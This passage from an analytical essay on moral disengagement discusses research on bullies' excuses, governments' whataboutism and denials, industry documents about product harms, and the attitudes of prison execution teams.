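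The negative effects of distortion are small. A pupil one standard deviation above another on distortion would score about 0.07 points lower on later indirect bullying, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (several times a week). The 95 percent confidence interval for the standardised effect runs from about −0.23 to −0.04 for indirect bullying, and from −0.21 to almost exactly zero for direct bullying. The models tested seven excuses against two kinds of bullying, and with 14 tests, a surprising result could arise by chance. Neither effect of distortion would remain significant after the strictest common correction for that many tests.

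### How a positive correlation turns negative

Sjögren and colleagues suggested that the negative effect comes from suppression, which happens when controlling for one variable changes what another appears to predict. *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* describes negative suppression as the type in which a variable's effect in the model has the opposite sign to its ordinary correlation with the outcome.

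A model with only two predictors shows how this can happen. For standardised scores, the effect of the first predictor depends on three correlations. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the formula as

effect of predictor 1 = (r1 − r2 × r12) / (1 − r12²),

where r1 and r2 are the correlations of each predictor with the outcome, and r12 is their correlation with each other.

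Let predictor 1 be distortion, predictor 2 be victim attribution, and the outcome be later indirect bullying. Distortion correlated 0.12 with the outcome, victim attribution correlated 0.27 with it, and the two excuses correlated 0.69 with each other. The result is

(0.12 − 0.27 × 0.69) / (1 − 0.69²) = −0.066 / 0.524 ≈ −0.13.

The numerator compares the actual correlation with the one that overlap alone would produce. If distortion were related to later bullying only because pupils who play down harm also tend to blame victims, its correlation with bullying would be 0.27 × 0.69, or about 0.19. The actual correlation was 0.12, so among pupils who blame victims equally, those who play down harm more must bully slightly less, even though they bully slightly more in the sample as a whole. The denominator is the share of the variation in distortion that does not overlap with victim attribution.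 Dividing by it expresses the effect per standard deviation of distortion.

This simplified model omits the other five excuses, earlier bullying, gender and school class, so its close match with the published −0.13 is partly a coincidence. For later direct bullying, it gives +0.06, but the full model gave −0.10, so overlap with victim attribution cannot be the whole explanation.

Earlier bullying works better as the second predictor. Distortion correlated 0.30 with indirect bullying in the first questionnaire, and earlier indirect bullying correlated 0.78 with later indirect bullying. Putting these figures into the formula gives

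(0.12 − 0.78 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²) ≈ −0.13.

For direct bullying, the same calculation gives about −0.09, close to the published −0.10. In the autumn, pupils who played down harm bullied more than other pupils, but in the spring they bullied less than their autumn behaviour predicted.

With only earlier indirect bullying as a control, the formula gives the other excuses effects on later indirect bullying of between zero and about −0.07. The effect of victim attribution is −0.05, compared with 0.10 in the full model. On these figures, the positive effects appear only when the model includes several overlapping excuses together. They need the same caution as the negative effect of distortion, even though the theory leads people to expect them.

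One possible reason is that pupils answered the first questions about excuses and bullying in the same sitting. A boy who gave outrageous answers as a joke in November would have scored high on both. If he then answered seriously in February, his reported bullying would have fallen, and his excuses would seem to predict the fall. The average bullying scores were only about 1.3 out of 5, so a few such pupils could make a noticeable difference. However, their joke answers would affect the scores for all the excuses, so they would not easily explain why distortion had the largest negative effect.

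### Whether bullies know they hurt

Sjögren and colleagues also offered the psychological explanation that some pupils may justify bullying or blame the victim while fully aware that it hurts. This fits the traditional definition of bullying, which includes an intention to harm. A pupil who spreads a rumour to make someone miserable has no reason to think it is harmless, but may still want to believe that the victim deserved it.

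If many bullies are like this, denying harm would be a poor sign of who will go on bullying. Schools would also achieve less by telling bullies that their victims suffer, because some bullies intend that suffering.

Pupils who have been bullied provide some indirect evidence. In *Moral Disengagement of Pure Bullies and Bully/Victims*, Shaw, Salmivalli and colleagues compared pupils who only bullied with pupils who both bullied and were bullied, in a sample of 1,895. Those who had also been victims distorted the consequences less, presumably because they knew what bullying felt like, yet they still bullied others. The difference was significant only when the researchers included pupils who had bullied or been bullied just once or twice, not when they limited the comparison to those involved every few weeks or more often.

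In the Swedish sample, pupils who reported more direct bullying in the autumn were more likely to play down harm at the time (correlation 0.40). The negative effect in the regression model comes from a narrower comparison between pupils who bully equally often and accept the other excuses equally but differ in how harmful they think bullying is. This effect doesn't mean that a typical bully recognises how much bullying hurts the victim, and the correlation is evidence against that idea.

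Another explanation is that some pupils were sincerely mistaken about the harm. A girl who teases a classmate because she thinks the classmate finds it funny may stop when she sees the classmate cry, whereas a girl who thinks the classmate deserves it has no such reason to stop. If this explanation is right, distortion would be a sign that the bullying is easier to correct. It also fits the prediction from Bandura's theory that clear evidence of harm should undo distortion.

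A lesson about how bullying affects victims could help distinguish the two explanations. If the pupils who persist already know that they hurt people, the lesson should have little effect on them. If pupils who play down harm are mistaken about it, the lesson should reduce bullying mainly among them. Researchers could give the lesson in randomly chosen classes and measure distortion and bullying before and after. Sjögren and colleagues instead proposed looking for groups of pupils with distinct combinations of excuses, such as high blame with low distortion.

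The short interval between questionnaires makes all these explanations harder to test. Bullying changed little in three months, so there was little change for the excuses to predict. A pupil who answered in December and again in February might also have counted the same incident twice, because both questionnaires asked about the past three months.

### Longer follow-ups

Over longer periods, distortion has predicted neither more nor less bullying. *Moral disengagement and bullying* surveyed 1,053 Swedish pupils at about age 12 and again at about 14. The distortion measure included the statement "People who get teased don't really get too sad about it." At age 12, distortion was related to bullying only among girls, and it did not predict bullying two years later for either sex. The distortion measure had low internal consistency at age 12 (alpha = 0.58), so the study could easily have missed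 a weak relationship.

Only one group of mechanisms predicted later bullying, the one Bandura called reconstruing the conduct. Two of the six statements used to measure it are about comparison. This group no longer predicted later bullying once the researchers controlled for bullying at age 12. Excuses at 12 had explained only 5 percent of the variation in girls' later bullying and 3 percent in boys'. The researchers thought that excuses might matter more at the time of the bullying than as a predictor of later bullying, which would fit Bandura's view that excuses depend on the situation.

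In Spain, Falla, Ortega-Ruiz and colleagues (2022) questioned 2,066 pupils three times at six-month intervals. They also found that only this group of mechanisms predicted bullying six months later, but their model did not control for earlier bullying. Comparison was again pooled with justification and euphemism, so the result cannot show whether comparison contributed anything. Marín-López and colleagues (2020) found that moral justification by itself predicted online bullying a year later, so justification may account for much of the group's effect.

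Studies that use composite scores can at least examine whether excuses or bullying come first, but their results conflict. *Moral Disengagement and School Bullying Perpetration in Middle Childhood* (2019) followed 1,354 Swedish pupils from about age 10 to 11. Pupils who accepted more excuses at 10 bullied more at 11 than their earlier bullying predicted. Bullying more at 10 also predicted accepting more excuses at 11, after accounting for the excuses pupils already accepted. This matches the cycle Bandura described, in which excuses and bullying each make the other easier.

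Earlier studies of adolescents in Australia, Switzerland and the United States had found that excuses predicted later aggression or bullying, but not the reverse. A Danish study by Obermann found that bullying predicted later excuses, but did not test the other direction. Age might explain some of the disagreement, since the Danish and Swedish pupils were younger. Perhaps children first make excuses for what they have already done, and by adolescence the excuses have become a habit that helps them do more. A study of Dutch adolescents by Sijtsema and colleagues does not fit this idea, because among boys antisocial behaviour predicted later excuses and excuses did not predict later antisocial behaviour.

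The best evidence that pupils bully first and play down the harm later also comes from Spain. Falla, Romera and Ortega-Ruiz (2021), in *Aggression, Moral Disengagement and Empathy*, questioned pupils three times over a year, and 1,810 completed the final questionnaire. Those who bullied more at the start played down harm more six months later, with a standardised effect of about 0.23. Those who played down harm more at that point had slightly less empathy after another six months, with effects of −0.09 for understanding other people's feelings and −0.07 for sharing them.

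This order would make sense if pupils who keep bullying gradually persuade themselves that it does no harm, and so become less sensitive to their victims. But the researchers did not control for how much the pupils played down harm, or how much empathy they had, at the start. Some pupils may have bullied because they already thought teasing was harmless, and still thought so six months later.

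## Governments that answer criticism by comparison or denial

Governments usually make their excuses in public, because they are answering an accusation and other countries may punish them, whereas a pupil who thinks teasing is harmless may never say so. Julia Morse, a political scientist who studies these exchanges, told UC Santa Barbara's news service that it matters who wins the contest over how the public sees the behaviour. Researchers in this field therefore measure whether an excuse persuades listeners, while Bandura wanted to know whether it eases the conscience of the person who makes it.

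In May 2021, Belarus forced a Ryanair passenger plane to land in Minsk and arrested a dissident who was on board. The United States and the European Union condemned this. Russia's foreign ministry replied that in 2013 the US government had forced down the Bolivian president's plane in Vienna, hoping to arrest the intelligence leaker Edward Snowden, and told the critics to stop applying double standards. Answering criticism by saying that the critic has done the same is called whataboutism.

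### Testing whataboutism on Americans

Chow and Levin (2024), in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*, tested whataboutism on 2,452 American adults in August and September 2021. Each person read two fictional news stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to an opposition candidate in France's presidential election. In the other, a foreign government held refugees in overcrowded centres, amid reports of violence and sexual assault, and planned to deport them all, including unaccompanied children. In both stories, the US government condemned the conduct and threatened punishment.

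Chow and Levin randomly varied whether the foreign government was Russia, Turkey or Germany, and how it replied. It made no comment, denied wrongdoing, or accused the United States of double standards by citing one of three misdeeds. The first was the torture of suspected terrorists, which was unrelated to either story. The second was similar conduct long ago, such as meddling in at least 23 elections between 1946 and 1959, or sending Jewish refugees back to Nazi Germany. The third was similar recent conduct, such as meddling in at least 23 elections since 2000, or detaining and deporting migrants at the Mexican border.

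People then said whether they approved of how the US government had behaved and whether they would support economic sanctions against the other country.

| Reply | Approved of US behaviour | Supported sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | 56% | 59% |
| Denial | 54% | 55% |
| Whataboutism: torture | 49% | 58% |
| Whataboutism: similar, long ago | 43% | 50% |
| Whataboutism: similar, recent | 38% | 49% |

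The recent comparison lowered approval by 18 points and support for sanctions by 10. Denial had no significant effect on either. The torture comparison lowered approval but barely changed support for sanctions, so people could think less of their government and still want it to impose them.

Replies that cited older misdeeds were less effective, as Chow and Levin had predicted, but the difference was 5 points for approval and only 1 for sanctions. Such small differences are surprising because Americans in an earlier test had clearly thought old cases less relevant. *APPENDIX of Diplomacy of Whataboutism and U.S. Foreign Policy Attitudes* reports that 53 percent considered US election meddling in the past decade relevant today, compared with no more than 22 percent for any decade before 2000.

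The reply worked about as well for Russia as for Germany, though Chow and Levin had also expected it to work better for a friendly country. Approval fell by 21 points when Russia made the recent comparison and by 22 when Germany did. It fell less for Turkey, mainly because the reply made almost no difference in the refugee story. Chow and Levin suspected Americans already had views about Turkey's part in the Syrian refugee crisis.

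The results for Russia and Germany may have been similar because listeners can check a claim about their own country without trusting the speaker. Participants in the experiment hardly needed to trust the speaker, because each story said that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the claim about the United States. Real governments' claims often come without such confirmation. The confirmation also makes it unfair to conclude that whataboutism works better than denial, because nobody confirmed the denial, and the election story stated as fact that US intelligence had discovered the interference.

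### Answering a true comparison

In January 2022, Chow and Levin surveyed another 3,200 Americans, this time including a reply from the US government. In some versions, a US spokesperson dismissed the comparison as a distraction. In others, the spokesperson either acknowledged a problem and described a response to it, or defended the American record. In the election story, the spokesperson defended that record by saying the United States had intervened to promote democracy. In the refugee story, the spokesperson said the country gave more humanitarian aid than any other and had resettled 3.3 million refugees since 1975.

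| What people read | Elections: approval | Elections: sanctions | Refugees: approval | Refugees: sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comment from the accused government | 58% | 59% | 57% | 60% |
| Recent whataboutism, no US answer | 38% | 47% | 40% | 49% |
| Whataboutism, then US dismissal | 38% | 50% | 46% | 50% |
| Whataboutism, then US defence | 41% | 49% | 47% | 55% |
| Whataboutism, then US admission | 41% | 51% | 50% | 56% |

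In the election story, none of the answers made a significant difference. In the refugee story, the defence and the admission both helped. The admission worked best, recovering about 10 of the 17 points of approval the United States had lost.

Chow and Levin suggested that Americans are more open to counter-arguments about human rights than about national security. Another possible explanation is the wording of the admissions, since a critic who has changed can answer "you do it too" better than one who has only held a review. In the refugee story, the spokesperson said that the United States had investigated the complaints and taken steps to improve conditions. In the election story, the spokesperson said only that the government had reviewed its policies and was committed to democratic values, not that it had stopped.

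### Denying the act, or denying that the law applies

In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) studied defences that do not mention the critic. In September 2024, they gave about 2,800 Americans two stories about an unnamed country. In one, news outlets reported that its troops may have invaded a neighbour, with hundreds of casualties. In the other, its government had reportedly imprisoned members of opposition groups, and dozens had died. The government either declined to comment or offered one of three defences. The table shows how each defence was worded in the invasion story. The effects are averages across both stories, compared with no comment.

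| Defence | What the government said about the invasion | Change in willingness to punish |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Separatists in the neighbouring country carried out the attack | −0.16 |
| Attack on the law's validity | It did attack, but the traditional norms against using force are obsolete | Not significant |
| Claim that the law does not apply | It did attack, but had to defend itself against countries that harbour terrorists | −0.28 |

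Willingness to punish was an index of support for a public demand to stop, economic penalties, expulsion from the UN Human Rights Council, and material help for the victims. A fall of 0.16 on this index is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and a fall of 0.28 is about a third. The 10-point fall in support for sanctions in the whataboutism experiment was also about a fifth of a standard deviation, though the questions were different.

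The two successful defences worked in different ways. Denial made people about 0.3 points less certain, on a five-point scale, that the government was responsible, but did not significantly change how bad they thought the conduct was. Claiming that the law did not apply made the conduct seem less bad but left their certainty unchanged.

Denial may have worked here but not in the whataboutism experiment because these stories left room for doubt. A report that troops "may have invaded" is easier to deny than something US intelligence has already discovered. Blaming separatists also gave people another account of the attack. In the human rights story, where the government said only that the arrests had not happened, denial had about half the effect it had in the invasion story, although the difference was not statistically significant.

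Some people then read a reply from a United Nations expert body. When the government had denied the invasion, the UN body said that physical evidence and eyewitness testimony confirmed the attack. Across both stories, replies of this kind fully offset the effect of denial. When the government had claimed self-defence, the UN body said that the attack was a flagrant violation of international law and that concerns about terrorism did not justify it. Replies of this kind raised willingness to punish by 0.10, a little over a third of the drop that the government's justification had caused, so people were still less willing to punish than if the government had said nothing.

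Morse and Pratt also reminded some people that critics had accused the UN of bias. The reminder did not significantly weaken the rebuttals, but it was only one sentence, which may be too little to change anyone's opinion of the UN.

### Officials responded in much the same way

Diplomats and defence officials hear governments respond to criticism in these ways as part of their work, so they might be harder to persuade than the public. Morse and Pratt messaged about 22,000 LinkedIn users who appeared to work in the foreign or defence ministries of nine countries and received 285 usable responses, a little over half of them from US officials.

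Once again, the claim that the law did not apply reduced willingness to punish. Denial also reduced it, although this result fell just short of statistical significance. Both effects were slightly, but not significantly, larger than among the public. A UN rebuttal again fully offset the denial but only partly offset the claim about the law.

Morse and Pratt also compared officials from richer Western countries (the "Global North") with officials from countries such as India, Pakistan and Nigeria. Among the northern officials, the claim that the law did not apply lowered willingness to punish by 0.64, or three-quarters of a standard deviation. It had no significant effect on the southern officials, who responded to denials instead. With so few people, even these large differences could easily be due to chance. Only 2 percent of those who received a message took part, and officials who answer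 surveys from strangers may not be typical.

### What evidence can undo

The UN rebuttals suggest that photographs and witnesses can help refute a government's denial of an invasion, but more proof that it happened is no help if the government admits the invasion and calls it self-defence. Whataboutism is similarly hard to refute when the comparison is true. The American spokesperson could dismiss the comparison, explain it or promise to do better, but could not show that it was false.

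This resembles the prediction from Bandura's theory that evidence of harm should undo distortion but not comparison. However, these experiments don't test that prediction cleanly, because the rebuttals differed as well as the defences. The UN body answered the denial with new evidence and the self-defence claim with a legal and moral judgement. Morse and Pratt suggested two reasons why the rebuttal to the self-defence claim was weaker. Americans may trust the UN more on facts than on right and wrong, or facts may persuade people more easily than moral judgements do, whoever is speaking.

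The UN body may also have answered the wrong part of the defence. The self-defence claim assumes that the neighbour was harbouring terrorists, and the UN statement did not challenge that. Evidence that there were no terrorists might have worked as well as the evidence against the denial. Comparisons also depend on facts, since the other act must have happened and must resemble the one under criticism. A false comparison should therefore be as open to refutation as a false denial, but Chow and Levin used only true ones.

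A better test would use a single harmful act. Some participants would hear the accused government play down the harm, and others would hear it point to a worse act. The same organisation would then give both groups the same evidence of harm. If Bandura's theory is right, the evidence should restore support for punishment mainly among those who heard the harm played down.

When the comparison is true, the accusation may be more effective coming from somebody else. Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, surveyed 6,742 people in India, South Africa, Turkey and Indonesia about alleged Russian war crimes in Ukraine. People who read that the United States had accused Russia became less likely to believe Russia was guilty and less supportive of sanctions. The same accusation from the International Criminal Court did not backfire, although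 most of its effects were too small to be significant. Nobody in the experiment mentioned American misdeeds, so some audiences evidently distrust a critic without prompting from the accused.

### How well these replies match Bandura's excuses

The denials that Morse and Pratt tested were about who had acted or whether anything had happened. A government that blames separatists for an attack can still accept that hundreds of people were hurt, so it is not distorting the consequences. It would distort them if it said that the casualties were few or the damage slight. Morse and Pratt do count some claims of this sort as denials, such as the Bush administration's attempt to blame the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq, on "a few bad apples", which made the problem look smaller than it was. But they did not test such claims in the experiment. The self-defence claim is closest to moral justification.

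Democratic governments also issue denials. In *States of Denial*, Smith examined how the British government responded to visits by UN human rights experts and found replies that fitted the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classification of denials.

Whataboutism looks more like advantageous comparison, but it does not need a worse act. The Russian ministry needed to show only that Belarus's critics had tolerated something similar when the Bolivian president's plane was forced down, not that the earlier incident was worse. In Chow and Levin's experiment, replies citing the acts that many people would consider worst were the least effective. Torture is arguably much worse than secretly funding a candidate, and sending refugees back to Nazi Germany is arguably worse than detaining migrants in bad conditions. If whataboutism worked by making the accused government's conduct look minor, those comparisons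 should have been the most effective. Similarity mattered more, which makes sense if listeners were thinking about hypocrisy. Whataboutism is therefore closer to what Sykes and Matza called condemnation of the condemners.

People's answers to other questions support this interpretation. Chow and Levin estimated that doubts about whether the US criticism was sincere accounted for about 32 percent of the loss of approval. Doubts about whether the US was the best country to police others accounted for 12 percent, and the belief that the two countries were morally equivalent for only 5 percent. These shares are uncertain because people answered the questions after saying whether they approved, and may have adjusted their answers to match. But their written comments, such as "Pot calling the kettle black," were similar to their answers.

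Chow and Levin also proposed a mechanism much closer to Bandura's. Americans who believe their country is unusually virtuous might find it painful to hear that it has done the same thing. To protect that belief, they might decide that the act isn't so bad. This would be moral disengagement by the audience, on behalf of its own country. But Chow and Levin did not ask how wrong people thought the foreign government's conduct was. Someone could have stopped approving of the US response while still thinking the interference in France was outrageous.

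A small pretest in the appendix, with 425 people, hints that this is what happened. Comparisons to recent, similar American misdeeds weakened the belief that the United States was morally superior more than other comparisons did. The choice of comparison did not significantly affect whether people thought the American criticism was justified. However, everyone in the pretest read some kind of whataboutism, so it cannot show whether whataboutism itself made the criticism seem less justified.

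These studies could not measure whether an excuse reduced a wrongdoer's guilt, because the governments in their stories were imaginary and the participants had done nothing wrong. A real spokesperson may not believe the excuse, but it could still affect the consciences of the soldiers, guards and officials who carry out the policy and hear their government defend it. Researchers would have to question those people to find out.

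### When a charge of double standards is fair

Philosophers use the term *tu quoque* ("you too") for the fallacy of rejecting a claim because the person making it does not live up to it. A doctor who smokes can still be right that smoking causes cancer. In *Whataboutisms*, Bowell (2023) argues that the mistake is dismissing what critics say because they are inconsistent. The inconsistency may be real and worth mentioning for other purposes.

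One such purpose is to challenge a principle that somebody applies selectively. *Whataboutisms and Inconsistency* analyses a critic who uses a general principle to support one conclusion but acts against another conclusion that it also supports. Suppose the United States argues that foreign money must stay out of French elections because voters should choose their own leaders. The same argument would keep American money out of other countries' elections. If the United States funds those elections anyway, it owes some reply, and can stop interfering, give up the principle or point to a relevant difference.

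Casey and Aikin (2024) objected in *What About Whataboutism?* that treating whataboutism as a charge of inconsistency misses how it helps or harms the argument itself. Even a fair point about the critic can take up all the time available for discussing the accused. Lo's *Hats off to ‘whataboutism’ for exposing Western hypocrisy*, in the South China Morning Post, accepted that the reply may be self-serving but argued that it often gives the audience context it needs.

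Comparison can even help establish what the rules are. At the Nuremberg trials, the lawyer for the German admiral Karl Dönitz presented evidence that the US Navy had used its submarines in much the same way as Germany. Chow and Levin note that Dönitz escaped punishment for unrestricted submarine warfare. If both sides in a war behave the same way, that is some evidence of which rules they accept, though it doesn't make their attacks less deadly.

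Some Americans in the surveys may have been reasoning consistently too. In the small pretest, 63 percent said it was acceptable for the United States to interfere in foreign elections to help friendly parties. Someone with that view who stops supporting sanctions against another country for similar interference may be applying one standard to both countries. It is also reasonable to disapprove of the US government's behaviour after learning that it condemned something it does itself.

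The fall in support for sanctions is harder to defend if people thought the interference was wrong. Secret payments to a candidate do the same damage to French voters regardless of what the United States has done elsewhere. But people might also doubt that a government with such a record would use sanctions fairly, and the survey did not distinguish that doubt from the belief that American meddling makes the payments acceptable.

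## Records and interviews from industries and execution teams

Psychologists have questioned some prison officers about carrying out executions, a harm the officers hear their government defend. Researchers have also studied what four industries wrote about products and dusts that made people ill. The harm in both cases was real and serious, whereas the athletes in the doping experiment and the Swedish pupils who read about teasing only imagined what they would do.

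### What four industries wrote about harm

In *Moral disengagement in the corporate world*, White, Bandura and Bero (2009) studied the tobacco, lead and vinyl chloride industries, and industries whose silica dust causes the lung disease silicosis. (Vinyl chloride is the gas used to make PVC plastic.) They coded internal documents and public statements about each industry's research activities, labelling the material by the mechanism of moral disengagement it contains. Bandura had written a manual for such coding in 2006. The documents they cite date from the 1920s to the 1990s.

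| Industry | Where many of the documents came from |
|---|---|
| Tobacco | An archive of company papers at the University of California, San Francisco |
| Lead | The historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, who had collected the papers of a trade association |
| Vinyl chloride | Rosner and Markowitz, and an online archive that a campaign group assembled |
| Silica | Rosner and Markowitz, and the US National Archives |

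White and colleagues found that each industry used all but one of the mechanisms. This shows that the excuses were present, but not that companies relied on them. If an excuse appears in only 2 percent of passages, a coder who reads 200 passages from one industry has a 98 percent chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). With 200 passages from each of the four industries, the chance of finding it in all four is about 93 percent.

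The choice of subject also favours finding distortion of consequences, because documents about research into whether a product harms people will naturally contain disputes about whether it does. White and colleagues cite a 1946 item from the Industrial Hygiene Foundation titled "Silicosis is not threat to workers' health". Silicosis is a disease, so the title makes sense only as a claim that few workers were in danger of getting it.

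A comparison with another risk can help or hurt a company. In an internal vinyl chloride industry paper that PBS published, the writer estimated that hairdressers might breathe in as much of the gas from spray cans as workers did in the industry's own plants, or more. This made the sprays look more dangerous. But a manager could have used the same figures to make an advantageous comparison, by reassuring plant workers that they breathed in no more of the gas than hairdressers did.

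Anyone who codes such documents has to decide what counts as an excuse. "The evidence is not yet conclusive" might be a fair summary in a tobacco memo from 1930 and a distortion in one from 1970. Two coders should therefore label the same passages separately, and they should agree more often than chance. If each labels 80 of 100 passages as disputing harm, they will agree on about 68 even if they choose the passages at random (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they agree on 84, the usual measure, Cohen's kappa, is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

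Even perfect agreement would not test Bandura's theory, because his eight mechanisms cover almost any defence a company could offer. A company can argue that its product does good, that other products are worse, that someone else made the decision, that nobody was hurt, or that the victims were careless. A company with a safe product would use many of the same arguments against a false accusation. To find out whether harmful industries make more excuses than others, researchers would also have to code documents from companies whose products were wrongly suspected of harm.

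### How the documents reached the researchers

Lawsuits against tobacco companies have made more than 14 million internal documents public. Lawyers ask for papers that bear on their case, and researchers then narrow the selection further, so the documents they study are not a random sample of what employees wrote. In *What Is Our Story?*, McDaniel and Malone (2015) used the archive to study how Philip Morris changed its account of itself. They began with broad search terms, took more specific ones from the documents they found, and collected 200 documents. This method suited their question, but a researcher who used it to search for excuses would find few memos without them.

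Some of the people who supplied documents on the other industries had also taken sides. Rosner (2009) recalled hearing from a firm seeking an expert to testify for the companies in a lead-paint trial, while preparing to testify for the state of Rhode Island in a major lead-paint case. The Environmental Working Group assembled the online archive on vinyl chloride and used it to argue that the chemical industry had hidden what it knew about the gas since the 1950s.

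None of this makes the documents false, and a company's minutes are still its own record even if an opponent found them. The selection matters most for questions of frequency, because nobody can use the documents to estimate how many employees made excuses, or how many objected and left no record. It matters much less for the main finding of White and colleagues, that people in these industries made such excuses at all.

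### Whether the writers believed it

Companies may publicly deny harm even when nobody inside them believes the denial. White and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also coding internal documents, which companies did not write to persuade customers. But internal documents can be guarded too. Lawyers controlled the tobacco industry's outside research programme, and some employees may have written with a future court case in mind.

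One advantage of documents over a single questionnaire is that they usually have dates. The minutes PBS published include an April 1969 meeting of the occupational health committee of the Manufacturing Chemists' Association, a trade body. Members voted 7 to 3 against accepting a report as submitted. The minutes list for removal a sentence recommending enough ventilation to keep vinyl chloride below 50 parts per million.

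The committee's minutes from November 1971 discuss a Dr Viola, who had found tumours in rats exposed to the gas. They record a warning that publishing his work in the United States "could lead to serious problems" for the industry. The warning is about the findings' effect on business and does not question whether they were true. This looks more like concealment than distortion of consequences. People who hide a finding because it is damaging may fully understand the harm, and may still need another excuse, such as the jobs that depend on the product.

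An industry does not feel guilt, so it is also unclear whose guilt these documents could have eased. Fida et al. (2024) discuss the idea that excuses spread through an organisation as employees pick them up from their leaders. If so, a denial that began as public relations could help a chemist or sales manager feel comfortable at work.

McDaniel and Malone describe how Philip Morris tried to persuade employees that its new emphasis on responsibility was consistent with its older account of itself. The company evidently cared what its staff thought, but employees might have wanted reassurance about profits as much as about right and wrong. Company files are poor evidence of which they wanted, and researchers learn more about guilt by asking the people who do the work.

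### Three groups of prison staff

Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo questioned staff at prisons in three Southern US states for *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005). The Death Penalty Information Center put the number of staff at nearly 250. The Argentine newspaper La Nación reported that the questionnaire had 19 statements, one of which was that the authorities now apply the death penalty in ways that minimise suffering.

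| Group | Part in executions | Response to the excuses |
|---|---|---|
| Execution teams | Carry out the execution | Accepted them most |
| Support teams | Comfort the families of the murder victim and the condemned prisoner | Rejected them most firmly |
| Other guards | None | Rejected them, but less firmly than support teams |

Executioners, more than other staff, justified the death penalty on moral, social and economic grounds, denied personal responsibility, and dehumanised prisoners. Osofsky and colleagues did not mention distortion of consequences or advantageous comparison in their summary of these results. Bandura later wrote, in the encyclopedia article *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, that execution teams used all the mechanisms. Both accounts could be right if executioners also accepted these two excuses more than other staff did, but by a smaller margin.

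The questionnaire was not well suited to measuring either excuse. Its nineteen statements covered eight mechanisms, an average of between two and three each. If two statements correlated no better than those in Bandura's 1996 questionnaire did on average, their alpha would be about 0.21. That much random error could easily hide a real difference between the groups in a single excuse.

Support teams rejected excuses more firmly than guards who took no part in executions, even though support teams are closer to an execution. The Death Penalty Information Center's conclusion from the study, that disengagement rises the closer staff are to the execution, therefore fits the execution teams but not the support teams. The need for an excuse doesn't explain the difference either, because the uninvolved guards had nothing to excuse.

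A likelier reason is that the jobs attract different people. Someone willing to sit with a grieving family may have been unusually compassionate before taking the job. If character affects who joins a support team, it may also affect who joins an execution team, which would explain some of the gap between executioners and everyone else.

### Playing down a death

Executioners have little room to distort the consequences of their work, because the prisoner dies in front of them. They can only play down how much the prisoner suffers, which is what Bandura had in mind when he applied this mechanism to executions. The questionnaire's statement about minimising suffering is a factual claim, and staff who have watched executions may know more than most people about whether it is true. The word "now" in the statement also invites comparison with older methods. An officer who agrees might be distorting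 the harm, comparing the present method with a crueller one, or honestly reporting what happened in the room.

Jurors are much further from the death, so they find it easier to play down. Bandura described research by Craig Haney and others on how American jurors decide to impose death sentences. Jurors expected appeal judges to make the real decision, and thought an execution was unlikely even if the sentence stood. One said of condemned prisoners, "You sit on death row and get old." This may be a reasonable estimate, but a juror who relies on it is choosing a death sentence on the assumption that nobody will carry it out. A retiring warden whom Bandura quotes thought there would be fewer executions if jurors had to draw straws to decide who started the injection.

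Bandura's example of advantageous comparison in executions is that the execution looks merciful next to the prisoner's crime. One executioner said that some inmates talked about killing people as casually as eating a bag of potato chips, and that this made the work easier. The comparison is hard to separate from blaming the victim, because the prisoner who did the worse thing is also the one about to die. It also differs from a lesser-evil argument, because the execution cannot prevent a murder that has already happened. A supporter of the death penalty might reply that executions deter future murders, but that is a justification that doesn't depend on comparing the execution with the prisoner's crime.

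Comparisons can also make officers feel worse about an execution. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Hidden Casualties* describes officers who were troubled because they had worked with many prisoners serving life for crimes as bad as, or worse than, those of the people they had helped to execute. Comparing the execution with the murder may instead make an officer feel better about it, and both comparisons can be accurate.

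How well an officer knows the prisoners could affect which comparison comes to mind. Some officers spend more time with people on death row than with their own families, and may come to see them as friends. One member of an execution team told the researchers, "By not knowing them, you can do your job." This resembles choosing not to click the button in the money games, except that the officer avoided learning about the person rather than the harm.

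### Why the work may get easier

Osofsky and colleagues also found that support staff who had taken part in more executions accepted more excuses. Bandura attributes this to support staff hearing victims' families describe how brutally their relatives died. He writes that staff change from "moral engagers to moral disengagers" as they take part in more executions. On this account, staff start the work first and then draw their excuses from what they hear there, including vivid descriptions of a worse act.

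Learning the details of a murder can also change somebody's mind for good reasons. A support worker who knew only that a man was convicted of murder, and then learned that he tortured the victim, might sincerely conclude that he deserves a harsher punishment. The questionnaire would count that change as moral disengagement even if the worker felt no guilt.

The pattern could appear even if nobody became more accepting of excuses. Suppose ten support workers start with a score of 2 for accepting excuses and ten others with a score of 4, so the average is 3. Six of the low scorers find the work so upsetting that they leave after one execution. The average for the 14 who remain is (4 × 2 + 10 × 4) / 14, or about 3.4. A researcher who compared experienced staff with new staff would see a rise.

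Members of execution teams described changes in themselves. One said that the job "just gets easier". Another was affected by their first execution but not by the next two or three, and found this disturbing: "It affected me that it didn't affect me." If excuses had settled this person's conscience, feeling calm should not have disturbed them. The officer seems instead to have got used to the work without being persuaded that it was harmless or right.

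Psychologists also have other explanations for such a change. In *It's Not Gonna Leave Any Scars*, Chiappetta and Johnson (2021) reanalysed three earlier publications about execution teams, treating executions as potentially traumatic for the staff. Numbness is a common reaction to trauma, so an officer who reports feeling nothing could be traumatised, practised at the job, or comfortable with an excuse. An interviewer would have to ask further questions to find out which.

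For some staff, taking part in executions does not get easier. ABA Journal's *Executioner was convinced he would be condemned to hell* describes Baxley, a former Marine who worked for South Carolina's prison service. After taking part in an execution, he had nightmares and stomach pains. He came to believe that killing for the government had damned him, and he stopped going to church. He presumably knew the standard justifications, which the law and his employer both supplied, but they did not protect him. Jeanne Woodford, a warden who oversaw four executions in California, said in KTOO's *Carrying out executions took a secret toll on workers* (2022) that killing a human being is hard and should be.

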